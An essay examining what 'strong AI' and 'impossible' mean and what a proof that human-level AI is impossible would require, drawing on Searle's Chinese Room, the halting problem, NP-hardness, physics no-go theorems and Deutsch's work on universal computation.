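# Would the Impossibility of Strong AI Need a Proof, and What Would the Proof Look Like?

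## What "strong AI", "impossible" and "proof" mean in this question

The field of artificial intelligence took its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer of research at Dartmouth College, as the computer scientist William Rapaport recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022). The four researchers behind the proposal based it on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. If no machine matches a person by the year 2200, will anything be left to explain?

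If attempts to build strong AI failed, some people would say that something must have prevented it and that scientists would need to explain what. Others would say that projects fail, and that this failure would be one more historical fact. Still others hold that a theorem already explains it. These answers are hard to compare because "strong AI" has two meanings and "impossible" has at least five.

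### Two senses of "strong AI"

In much current writing, "strong AI" means a machine that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, from conversation and mathematics to learning an unfamiliar job. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a plainer name is human-level AI.

A machine that "matches" human performance can still make mistakes. In Rapaport's example, a large random sample of people pick out pictures of cats, and their score becomes the standard. That score is imperfect because people miss blurry cats and disagree about whether a baby tiger counts.

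The other sense comes from the American philosopher John Searle. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, with understanding and other mental states. "Weak AI" was his name for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and he had no objection to it. (The weak label has drifted as well. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, weak AI is the position that machines do or will act intelligently, which is a good deal more than a research tool.)

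Searle argued against strong AI in his sense with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, along with English rules for matching the symbols by shape alone and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the second batch a story, the third batch questions about the story, and the rules a program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, because a computer running the program has nothing that the man lacks.

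The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only a component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still not know what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also surveys critics who hold that a running program might create a mind distinct from the man's. If it did, the man's failure to understand Chinese would not show that the new mind also failed to understand it.

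The Chinese Room argument assumes that the room produces fluent Chinese, whether or not it understands the language. Searle stated that a system could duplicate the inputs and outputs of a native speaker and still understand nothing. Accepting his argument therefore gives no reason to expect engineers to fail at anything. To predict failure from the Chinese Room, one would have to add that some tasks are beyond any system that lacks understanding, and Searle's set-up assumes the opposite for conversation. Searle also held that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines that do.

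In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats whether AI will match human performance as logically distinct from whether it will "truly think". Either could happen without the other. A program might conceivably understand simple stories about restaurants but fail at everything else, and a machine might do every job in the economy without understanding anything. The supposition about 2200 concerns performance, so it concerns human-level AI.

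### Five claims that share the word "impossible"

Someone in 2200 who says that human-level AI "turned out to be impossible" could mean several things, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

Strong AI might be impossible because the idea contains a contradiction. For example, no fraction gives exactly 2 when multiplied by itself. If one did, we could write it in lowest terms, but its top and bottom would then both have to be even, so it would not be in lowest terms. A claim like this needs only a proof, which no measurement could strengthen and no amount of funding could get around.

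Something can also be impossible because physics forbids it. A perpetual motion machine involves no contradiction, but it would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists accept because of a very large body of experiments. This kind of impossibility is only as certain as the law behind it, and some laws of physics have turned out to hold only within limits.

Playing perfect chess would break no law of logic or physics, but it may take too much time and space. For tic-tac-toe, a diagram of every possible move and reply fits on a sheet of paper. Rapaport points out that the same diagram for chess would take more space and time than the universe contains, and he concludes that perfect chess is mathematically possible but practically intractable. However, the size of the diagram rules out only one method, searching through every line of play. To show that a task is intractable, one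 also has to rule out shortcuts. Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from heaps, has such a shortcut. Heaps of a million matches also produce an enormous diagram, but a short calculation on the binary digits of the heap sizes finds a winning move whenever there is one.

What "impossible" means also depends on the task. Rapaport notes that computers already play nearly perfect chess using heuristics, which are procedures that solve a related problem whose answer is good enough for the original one. Similarly, he would count a demonstration that every aspect of cognition is computable as a success for AI in theory, though it would leave open whether anyone could build a computer that performs those computations.

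The obstacle might also be the limits of human ability. No chimpanzee will ever design a radio, although radios are cheap and break no laws of physics, and humans might be similarly unable to design a human-level machine. Support for this would have to come from facts about human minds and the search methods available to them. Such facts are hard to establish because people invent new methods. Rapaport observes that before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, physicists could have looked at the mathematics they had and concluded that planetary motion was beyond understanding.

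Finally, people might never build strong AI even if it is possible. No one walked on the Moon for more than fifty years after December 1972 because of budgets and political priorities. Astronauts had already landed six times, so no principle prevented them from returning. Rapaport calls a lack of funding an "obvious but uninteresting" reason for AI to fail, and he borrows similar "defeaters" from the philosopher David Chalmers, namely disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Establishing any of these would take historical evidence rather than a mathematical proof.

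Here, a *barrier* is a general mathematical or physical principle that would prevent human-level AI. A contradiction, a law of nature or an unavoidable resource requirement could be a barrier, but a cancelled budget or a shortage of ideas could not. *Proof* in the strict sense is mathematical, and an *impossibility result* is a theorem that nothing in a defined class can do a defined task. Applying such a theorem to real machines also requires evidence that the machines and the task fit the definitions.

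### What programs can and cannot compute

A theorem about all possible programs requires a definition of a program. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 by studying how people calculate and reducing the process to an imaginary device, now called a *Turing machine*. It has a finite table of rules and a head that sits over one square of a tape at a time. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. The rule specifies what the head writes, which way it moves, and whether the machine changes state or stops.

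A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only three rules. The head starts on the last digit. On a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; on a 0, it writes 1 and stops; on a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the next 0 to a 1 and stops, leaving 1100 (twelve) on the tape.

With a bigger table, a Turing machine can multiply, sort a list or play chess. Since a table is itself a string of symbols, Turing could design a *universal* machine, which reads any other machine's table off its tape and does what that machine would do. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. According to the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, which means roughly every procedure that a person could follow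 step by step with pencil and paper and without insight.

A problem is *computable* if some program always finishes with the right answer. For example, a program can determine whether any whole number greater than 1 is prime by trying every smaller divisor greater than 1 and then stopping. A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no program answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Turing's 1936 work contains the essential proof that no program can do this for all programs and inputs.

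Undecidability means that no single method works in every case, but it does not mean that any particular case is unsolvable. Many cases are easy. A program that prints one word and ends will stop, and a program that only repeats a single step forever will not. A harder case is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, so knowing whether it stops would tell us whether the conjecture is true.

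### What programs can compute at a bearable cost

Many computable problems are *intractable*, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows too fast with their size for any realistic computer. One example is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns. Ten towns allow 181,440 round trips, and a computer can check them all in an instant. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take nearly two years to check at a billion trips a second. Checking every trip through thirty towns at the same rate would take some ten thousand times the present age of the universe.

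Cleverer methods do far better than that and handle thirty towns easily in practice, but nobody has found a method that stays fast for every list as the lists grow. "Fast" here technically means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square. For 60 towns the square is 3,600, while a number of steps that doubles with each added town exceeds 10¹⁸.

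The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly. "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP because anyone given a route can add up the distances. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. A problem that is NP-hard and also in NP is *NP-complete*. The salesperson problem is NP-hard. Most complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but no one has proved it.

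A claim that one problem is "at least as hard as" another rests on a *reduction*, a proof that a solver for the first would also solve the second. Suppose a railway map shows which of ten towns have direct lines between them, and we want to know whether a passenger can make a round trip on those lines that visits each town exactly once. We can make a table in which two towns are 1 unit apart if a line joins them and 2 units apart if none does, then give it to a solver for the salesperson problem. The shortest tour has length 10 if the round trip exists and at least 11 if it doesn't. A fast solver for the salesperson problem would therefore also solve the railway problem quickly, so the salesperson problem is at least as hard.

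To prove a new problem hard, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one, and the translation itself has to be fast. Translating in the opposite direction doesn't prove hardness, because even an easy question, such as which of two numbers is larger, can be translated into a problem about tours.

NP-hardness is also a *worst-case result*: it concerns the hardest instances, and those that arise in practice may be very different. If all the towns lie on a circle, for example, the shortest tour follows the circle. Rapaport gives the example of mapping software, which solves special cases of the salesperson problem every day, sometimes by finding routes that are only good enough. Even if finding the best route is hard, finding a decent one may not be.

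### From programs to physical things

The Church–Turing thesis covers what a person can do by following rules, not what a physical system such as a river or a brain does. The *physical Church–Turing thesis* is the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version in 1985, which some writers call the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* cautions that some claims now called the Church–Turing thesis are at best very distantly related to what Church and Turing proposed.

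The physical thesis is a claim about nature, and the discovery of a physical process that reliably solved the halting problem would overturn it. The thesis matters here because of the existence argument, the inference that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a physical system that is already intelligent. But the thesis does not imply that the brain is a computer. Rapaport separates whether cognition is *computable* from whether brains *compute* it, and cognition could be computable even if brains do not compute it. The thesis also does not imply that a simulation has every property of the original. As Searle remarked, a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet. And the thesis, as stated, sets no limit on the resources a simulation may need, so a faithful simulation of some physical system could exist in principle and still take longer to run than the universe will last.

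## What a proof of impossibility would have to show

The proof that no program solves the halting problem takes an arbitrary program and shows that it fails, so nobody has to examine programs one at a time. A proof that human-level AI is impossible would likewise have to show that every possible machine fails, including machines that nobody has designed yet.

### A theorem about every program

Suppose someone claims to have a solver for the halting problem, a program that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual refutation. We write a program, q, that contains the solver. Given the text of a program p, q uses the solver to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. (A program can take its own text as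 input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own text.) If the solver outputs "stops", q goes into an endless loop. If the solver outputs "runs forever", q stops at once.

When q runs on its own text, it loops forever if the solver outputs "stops" for this case, and it stops if the solver outputs "runs forever". Either way, the solver is wrong on at least this case. The argument doesn't depend on how the solver works, so it applies to every possible solver.

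Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this argument. Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and that the word "halt" never appears in the paper. He proved that no program can determine whether a given machine will keep printing digits forever, and then that none can determine whether a machine will ever print a particular symbol. The printing problem translates easily into the halting problem and back, so Hamkins and Nenu think Turing deserves qualified credit. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

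A program could still be right about nearly all the cases people care about, or output "don't know" when it gets stuck.

### A ban that rests on a law

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or claimed solutions to three old geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. The Academy had seen many failures, but it had no proof that the geometry problems were unsolvable and no general theory of energy. Mathematicians proved the three constructions impossible in the following century. Physicists formulated the conservation of energy in the 1840s, which implies that perpetual motion is impossible.

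One popular design for a perpetual motion machine is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, so that this side always looks heavier. An examiner can use conservation of energy to reject it without finding the mistake in the geometry. Over one full turn, every weight returns to its starting height, so gravity supplies no net energy, while friction removes some, and the wheel must slow down. The same argument rules out designs that use magnets or floats, and designs that nobody has thought of.

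*Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, an article on Mind Matters, whose publisher defends human exceptionalism, uses this example to dispute the saying that science cannot prove a negative. The example is fair, but "prove" means something weaker here than it did for the halting problem. As the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), a proof is no better than its assumptions, and nobody can verify once and for all that a mathematical description fits the world.

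### A valid derivation from a premise that need not hold

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the odds of each result of a measurement. Einstein and some other physicists suspected that particles have further properties, now called *hidden variables*, that settle each result in advance, much as the motions of individual molecules determine the temperature of a gas. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that no such variables could exist unless quantum mechanics was false.

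Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the argument to four assumptions. The controversial one is von Neumann's assumption that the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure the quantities together. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule, but von Neumann also applied it to hypothetical groups of particles whose hidden variables are all the same. Every particle in such a group gives the same result for a given quantity, so the average equals the individual result. The rule then requires the result for a sum of quantities to equal the sum of the results for each quantity.

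*On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982), by the physicist John Bell, gives a simple example of what goes wrong. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either +1/2 or −1/2 in the standard units. Quantum mechanics represents the spin along the diagonal halfway between horizontal and vertical as the sum of the horizontal and vertical spins divided by √2. If individual results followed that formula, the diagonal result would be (±1/2 ± 1/2)/√2, which is 0 or about ±0.71, never ±1/2. So no hidden variables can satisfy von Neumann's rule, and his derivation is valid.

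However, there is no reason why hidden variables should satisfy it. Measuring the diagonal spin takes a separate experiment with the apparatus at a new angle, and only the averages have to add up. For electrons prepared with a horizontal spin of +1/2, the average vertical spin is 0 and the average diagonal spin is about 0.35, which is (1/2 + 0)/√2, as the rule requires. But each diagonal result is either +1/2 or −1/2, and about 85% are positive.

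A counterexample also existed. In 1952 David Bohm developed Louis de Broglie's 1927 idea into a theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. The only randomness is in the starting positions, and the theory reproduces the statistical predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics for particles moving well below the speed of light. Bell wrote that he "saw the impossible done", and he closed his article with the suspicion that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination".

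The German philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann had found the gap by 1935, but few people noticed. Two physicists still called von Neumann's answer "rather decisive" in 1963, eleven years after Bohm's papers. Bell published his criticism in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966). Jeffrey Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), and Dennis Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), argue that Bell misread von Neumann, and that the rule about averages merely defines what a "sum" of incompatible quantities means. Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule is a substantive claim that could be false. Their reply seems right. Whichever reading is correct, Bohm's theory shows that the argument does not exclude hidden variables in general.

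Impossibility arguments in physics often have this structure. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes them as contradictions between a goal and a set of other commitments, including physical assumptions and the mathematics that represents them. The contradiction does not determine which commitment to drop. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time cannot combine, except trivially, with the "internal" symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. Much of the research on the question stopped, but within a few years three groups combined them using a more general kind of algebra than the theorem assumed. Dardashti reports that none of their original papers mentioned the theorem. He recommends treating a new no-go theorem as a guide to which assumptions to vary.

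Bell's own theorem of 1964 has held up much better. It covers every theory in which each result depends only on local conditions and on hidden variables that the particles have shared since they last interacted. In one standard version, a certain combination of correlations cannot exceed 2 in any such theory, while quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments agree with quantum mechanics. The theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, because that theory lets distant particles influence each other.

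### A negative that most experts believe without a proof

The belief that NP-hard problems have no fast method is usually stated in terms of a second class, *P*, which contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve fast. Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem fast can check an answer fast. The *P versus NP* question, open since the early 1970s, is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

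The experts' confidence that P does not equal NP comes largely from reductions. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are all NP-complete, and researchers have since added thousands more from fields such as scheduling, packing and circuit design. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. An airline trying to schedule its crews and an engineer trying to lay out a chip may therefore be looking for the same discovery without knowing it, and fifty years of failures in different fields all count as evidence for one claim. Testing whether a number is prime had no such connections to other problems, and in 2002 three computer scientists in India found the first test that was provably fast for every number without relying on chance or an unproved conjecture.

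The method that settled the halting problem cannot resolve P versus NP. It does not examine how the supposed solver works, and it would work just as well if every program could also consult some extra source of answers. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no argument with this property can settle the question, because one such source would make the two classes equal and another would make them different. The blog post *no go theorems* (2013) describes a family of such results, each showing that a particular style of argument cannot prove a particular thing.

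### Four grades of negative knowledge

These examples support their negative conclusions to very different degrees.

| Grade | Example | Support | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No program solves the halting problem | A mathematical proof | An error in the proof |
| Consequence of a law | No machine runs forever while doing work | A derivation from a well-tested law | Evidence that the law fails |
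| Well-supported conjecture | No NP-complete problem has a fast method | Many linked failures, and reductions between problems | One fast method |
| Bare record of failure | Nobody had a proven fast test for primes before 2002 | Unsuccessful attempts | One success |

Von Neumann's argument is hard to place in the table because it contains both a mathematical theorem and a claim that nature has no hidden variables. The claim about nature depended on a premise that nobody had good reason to accept.

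Hossenfelder doubts that a record of failure can establish a fundamental limit. Researchers may lack some knowledge or data, and as long as they keep looking, a lack of progress shows only that progress has not been possible yet. She is right that failure alone cannot establish a limit, but it can still be evidence for one. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly people have searched and whether their attempts were independent, which is why fifty years of failure on NP-complete problems are stronger evidence than fifty years of failure on a single puzzle.

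### Five requirements for a proof against human-level AI

A proof that human-level AI is impossible would need:

1. a precise definition of the target;
2. a class of machines that includes everything anyone could build;
3. a demonstration that no machine in the class reaches the target;
4. bounds that matter at realistic sizes, if the obstacle is cost;
5. a reason why the argument does not apply to human brains.

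The definition is hard to get right, partly because it may demand too much. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey more than forty results and conjectures, several of which rule out only perfect performance. One result is that people cannot predict precisely and consistently what a superhuman system will do. They note that this still allows imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. People are not flawless either, so a proof that no machine can be flawless would not rule out human-level AI.

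A definition that is too modest causes the opposite problem. Suppose the target is to hold a humanlike written conversation of up to 10,000 characters, using an alphabet of 50. There are roughly 10^17,000 possible conversations. That number is finite, so a program could in principle contain a table with a humanlike reply for every point in every conversation. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981. Nobody could build the table, but it exists mathematically, so the target is computable. A task that no program can do must have infinitely many cases, and no person has ever dealt with infinitely many cases of anything. The definition would therefore have to go beyond everything people have demonstrably done and still be a fair description of what people can do.

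The class of machines that a proof covers may also leave out something obvious. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, gives an example with three entangled particles. No theory of the local kind that Bell considered can reproduce the results of certain measurements on them, but an ordinary machine can if one of its parts sends a single bit to another. The theorem is correct, but an engineer can ignore it because parts of machines send each other signals all the time. Similarly, Brcic and Yampolskiy list "no-flattening theorems", which show that neural networks with few layers are inefficient at approximating networks with many, so the natural response is to add layers.

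Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results by mechanism, which gives a useful list of forms the proof could take: *deduction*, *induction*, *indistinguishability*, *trade-offs* and *intractability*. Deduction results, such as the halting theorem, often apply a system to itself. Induction results exploit the fact that many models fit the same limited experience. Indistinguishability results concern different causes that produce the same data, so that even unlimited data cannot separate them. Trade-off results show that no design can satisfy several demands at once, and intractability results concern resources. However, Brcic and Yampolskiy state that they assume intelligent behaviour to be computable, so they catalogue limits on intelligent machines while taking for granted that such machines can exist.

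Fourth, a proof of exponential growth has to give constants and apply to the cases that a human-level machine would actually meet. If a method takes 2^(n/100) steps for a problem of size n, the number of steps grows exponentially, but a problem of size 3,000 needs only about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in roughly a second. Physics also limits computation, but Brcic and Yampolskiy call the current limits "quite loose".

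Human brains are physical systems that perform at human level, so a proof that no physical system can do so must have at least one false premise. A proof that strong AI is impossible therefore has to identify something that brains have and that no buildable machine could have.

The Mind Matters article tries to do this with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which people then scored about 85% and the best program about 30%. The article treats a person who solves them as a "halting oracle", something that can answer every halting question and so cannot be a program. But a program can store the answers to any finite set of puzzles, so no score on such a test could show that a person is doing something uncomputable. Programs have since passed the human score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that an Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test.

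There is a deeper difficulty, which I would expect to defeat most attempts.

If neurons depend on some unusual physical process, people could also build a device that uses the same process or is made of living neurons. The more kinds of machine a proof covers, the harder it is to exclude brains. Someone who believes that minds are not wholly physical can avoid this problem, but the proof then depends on that belief.

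### What a successful proof would commit its holder to

Suppose someone defines an unlimited family of problems, proves that no program solves them all, and finds convincing evidence that people can. Arguments from Gödel's theorem, a 1931 result about the limits of formal proof, are meant to establish something like this. Anyone who accepted such a conclusion would have to reject the physical Church–Turing thesis, because the brain would be a finite physical system that no universal computer can simulate. They should also expect neuroscientists to find an uncomputable process in brain tissue. The proof would rule out only computers, since a machine that used this process might still succeed.

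A proof of intractability might show that a program needs at least 10⁵⁰ steps to learn to behave like a person. The Ingenia theorem, a 2024 result about learning human behaviour from data, is an attempt at such a proof. A proof like this would probably assume that P and NP differ, or something similar, in which case it would be no more certain than that conjecture. Anyone relying on it would also have to explain how a brain that runs on about 20 watts manages without that much computation. Perhaps the brain's physical processes would take any computer too many steps to simulate, which the physical Church–Turing thesis allows. Or perhaps evolution did most of the computation, as a search over hundreds of millions of years, but then engineers could skip most of that search by copying its result from living brains.

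A physical proof would show from a law of nature that no artificial device can think as well as a person, much as physical laws rule out perpetual motion. The known laws are unpromising for this purpose because none of them distinguishes things that grew from things that were manufactured. Conservation of energy, for example, applies equally to a horse and a steam engine. The proof would need either a new law that makes this distinction or an argument that some structure necessary for such thinking can arise only through growth. The argument about growth would still leave open the possibility of growing the machine.

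Finally, someone might prove that human abilities are unlearnable. Infinitely many programs fit any finite record of behaviour but differ in what they would do next, and the proof would show that no artificial learner can reliably choose a humanlike one. Children do learn, so they must have a suitable *inductive bias*, meaning built-in preferences that let a learning system generalise from limited data. The proof would therefore have to show that designers can never supply a bias that works as well. Otherwise it would exclude only learners that start with no useful preferences, and the no free lunch theorems already show that such learners have no general advantage over guessing. This is a lot to show, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Whatever part of a child's bias is inherited must fit into that space, and the proof would have to establish that nobody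 could ever copy it or find a substitute.

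## The view that failure would need a theoretical explanation

Many people who think human-level AI must be possible argue that if it were impossible in principle, this could not be a *brute fact*, meaning a fact with no further explanation. Some principle would have to prevent it, they say, and nobody knows of one. They expect an explanation because people who learn that something cannot be done at all usually learn what prevents it. Conservation of energy prevents perpetual motion, and relativity prevents signals from travelling faster than light. Engineers can also fail to build something because they run out of money or ideas, but that is different from its being impossible in principle.

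The principle would also have to forbid human-level machines while permitting both brains and computers. One possible principle is that people have souls that do part of their reasoning, but this would involve something outside known physics. Another is that living cells suit the computations behind intelligence so well that silicon would need vastly more power for the same result, but this would not rule out a machine grown from cells. A third is that no mind can understand a system as complex as itself, but evolution produced brains without understanding anything, so producing a brain doesn't require understanding it.

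### Deutsch's dichotomy

David Deutsch turned this intuition into a general argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In a passage that the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* reprints, he sorts all conceivable transformations of physical objects into three kinds. Some never happen because a law of nature forbids them. Some happen spontaneously, as when hydrogen collapses into stars. Others happen only where the necessary knowledge exists. Trees turn air and water into wood using knowledge in their genes, and people turn raw materials into radio telescopes using knowledge in their brains. Deutsch holds that any transformation the laws of nature don't forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge".

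Deutsch argues by contradiction. If no law forbade some transformation, but technology could never achieve it no matter what people knew, then every attempt would fail, and that would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, which must be a law of nature or a consequence of one. So a law would forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption. Applied to AI, the argument implies that turning sand and copper into a machine that matches a person either violates a law of nature or is possible with the right knowledge.

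Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, tried to rebuild physics on this dichotomy. Physicists usually predict what will happen from a starting state and laws of motion. Constructor theory starts instead from statements about which transformations can be caused and which cannot. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) says these statements hold whether or not the transformations occur. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably something could perform it. Deutsch concludes that any valid argument for impossibility must ultimately rely on a law of nature. He complains that disputes about controlled fusion, immortality and, in earlier times, aeroplanes rested more on intuition than on science.

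Constructor theory is still speculative. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), which Deutsch wrote with Chiara Marletto, presents its principles as conjectures. The premise that every regularity has an explanation is also open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that laws of nature merely summarise what happens, and Deutsch acknowledges that the theory is incompatible with this view.

Even if the dichotomy is correct, it does not imply that a law would have to explain a failure to build human-level AI. Nobody has made a solid gold ball 100 metres across, and perhaps nobody ever will. No law forbids it, but it would take more than forty times as much gold as people have ever mined. Nobody will ever make a solid ball of uranium-235 that size either, because a ball of more than about 50 kilograms starts a runaway chain reaction. Nobody has made either ball, but the laws of physics rule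 out only the uranium one.

Deutsch accepts the distinction between a task that is impossible and one that is possible but never performed. If nothing ever performs a possible task, he writes, that "may just be an accidental regularity", and a lack of knowledge or wealth is only a "parochial" obstacle. AI projects could therefore fail for two centuries without any barrier to AI. There would have to be a barrier only if the projects would have failed no matter what anyone knew, and nobody can observe that directly.

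Although Deutsch thinks AGI could be impossible only if a law ruled it out, he attributes the failures up to 2012 to ignorance, not to any barrier. In an abridged version of his essay "Creative Blocks" from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades, but that AGI must be possible. He blamed mistaken ideas about how knowledge grows, especially the idea that a mind is a device for translating experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. He thought it plausible that a single missing idea stood in the way.

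### Whether "given the right knowledge" hides the difficulty

An encrypted file is easy to open with the key. A typical modern key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. No law of nature forbids opening the file, but that doesn't help someone without the key. Perhaps human-level AI is similar, and a program for it exists that would run on an ordinary computer, but nobody can find it.

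Someone searching for the key to a file can recognise it because the file opens. Deutsch thinks AI researchers lack even this advantage. The discussion post *Creative blocks* quotes a passage from the full essay in which he argues that programmers cannot specify what distinguishes human brains in the way they can specify the other attributes of programs.

Deutsch can reply that opening a file without the key is a different task from opening it with the key. His dichotomy covers tasks that someone must perform in a given time with given resources, so a task can be impossible because the resources are too small. Deutsch gives the example of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold, using at most energy *E*. Relativity makes this impossible if *E* is less than (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. In practice, the minimum is presumably much higher. On a graph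 of *m* against *E*, the line between possible and impossible tasks also shows the minimum energy each task requires. In the same way, if nobody could find the program for human-level AI, the theoretical explanation would concern the resources the search requires.

This reply saves the dichotomy but weakens its implications for AI. If the dichotomy takes the necessary knowledge as given, it implies that human-level AI is achievable, but not that people will ever achieve it. If people have to find the knowledge themselves, they might fail because the search is too long for them, even though no law forbids the machine. The people of 2200 would then have an explanation for the failure, but it would concern the limits of human search rather than the limits of machines.

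The comparison to an encrypted file is probably too pessimistic, though. Designers can build on a program that is slightly more capable than the last one, whereas a nearly correct key doesn't help anyone decrypt the file. Researchers can also study working brains. Evolution found brains through a blind search, although it may have been lucky.

### The existence argument

The existence of brains offers a more direct reason to think that human-level AI is possible. The blog post Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) remarks that Deutsch could simply have argued that a machine must be able to do whatever a brain does, but he relied on the universality of computation instead. Together, the two ideas give the following argument:

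1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. So, with the right program, a universal computer can simulate a human brain.
4. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would perform cognitive tasks as well as the brain does.
5. So some program would give a universal computer human-level performance.

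People who believe that an immaterial soul does some of our thinking can reject the argument at the start, since a simulated brain would leave out the soul. Searle could accept the conclusion, which does not mention understanding. His remark that a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet is also a weak objection here. Rapaport points out that a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really writes music, rather than merely simulating it. Many cognitive tasks are like this, including proving theorems, since a correct proof is correct even if a simulated mathematician produces it.

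Most of the dispute therefore concerns the premise that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.

### What Deutsch proved in 1985

In the full version of "Creative Blocks", which the link post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes, Deutsch wrote that the universality of computation was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. His 1985 paper, *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, is more careful. It proposes as a physical principle that a universal computer can *perfectly* simulate every finite physical system that could really exist, meaning that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the simulation from the original.

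A Turing machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics. A pendulum can start at any angle in a continuous range, but the possible inputs to a Turing machine form a list, and no list can include every angle. The machine can only approximate the pendulum, though as closely as anyone likes.

Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose bits can be in *superpositions*, which are weighted combinations of 0 and 1. It has all the operations of a Turing machine and eight more that act on a single bit. He showed that sequences of these operations can approximate, as closely as desired, any change that quantum theory allows in a single bit, and then extended the result one bit at a time to any finite number of bits. The computer can only approximate a perfectly isolated system. But real systems always pick up some noise from their surroundings, and Deutsch showed that the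 computer can match a noisy system exactly by choosing at random among several programs with the right probabilities.

By the resulting theorem, this computer can perfectly simulate any system with a *finite-dimensional state space*, meaning that a finite list of numbers describes its quantum state. The theorem does not establish that brains, or any other real objects, are such systems. Deutsch wrote that the question of whether nature obeys his principle "must remain open" until physicists better understand the state space and dynamics of the universe. He offered some evidence from black hole theory, which implies that a region with a given surface area has only finitely many distinguishable states. He also treated the principle like the conservation of energy, as a claim that experiments could indirectly refute.

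The restriction to finite state spaces matters. *On Quantum Programming Languages* (2024) describes a paradox from the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which an operation on an infinite-dimensional quantum system would solve the halting problem. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and some versions could be true and others false.

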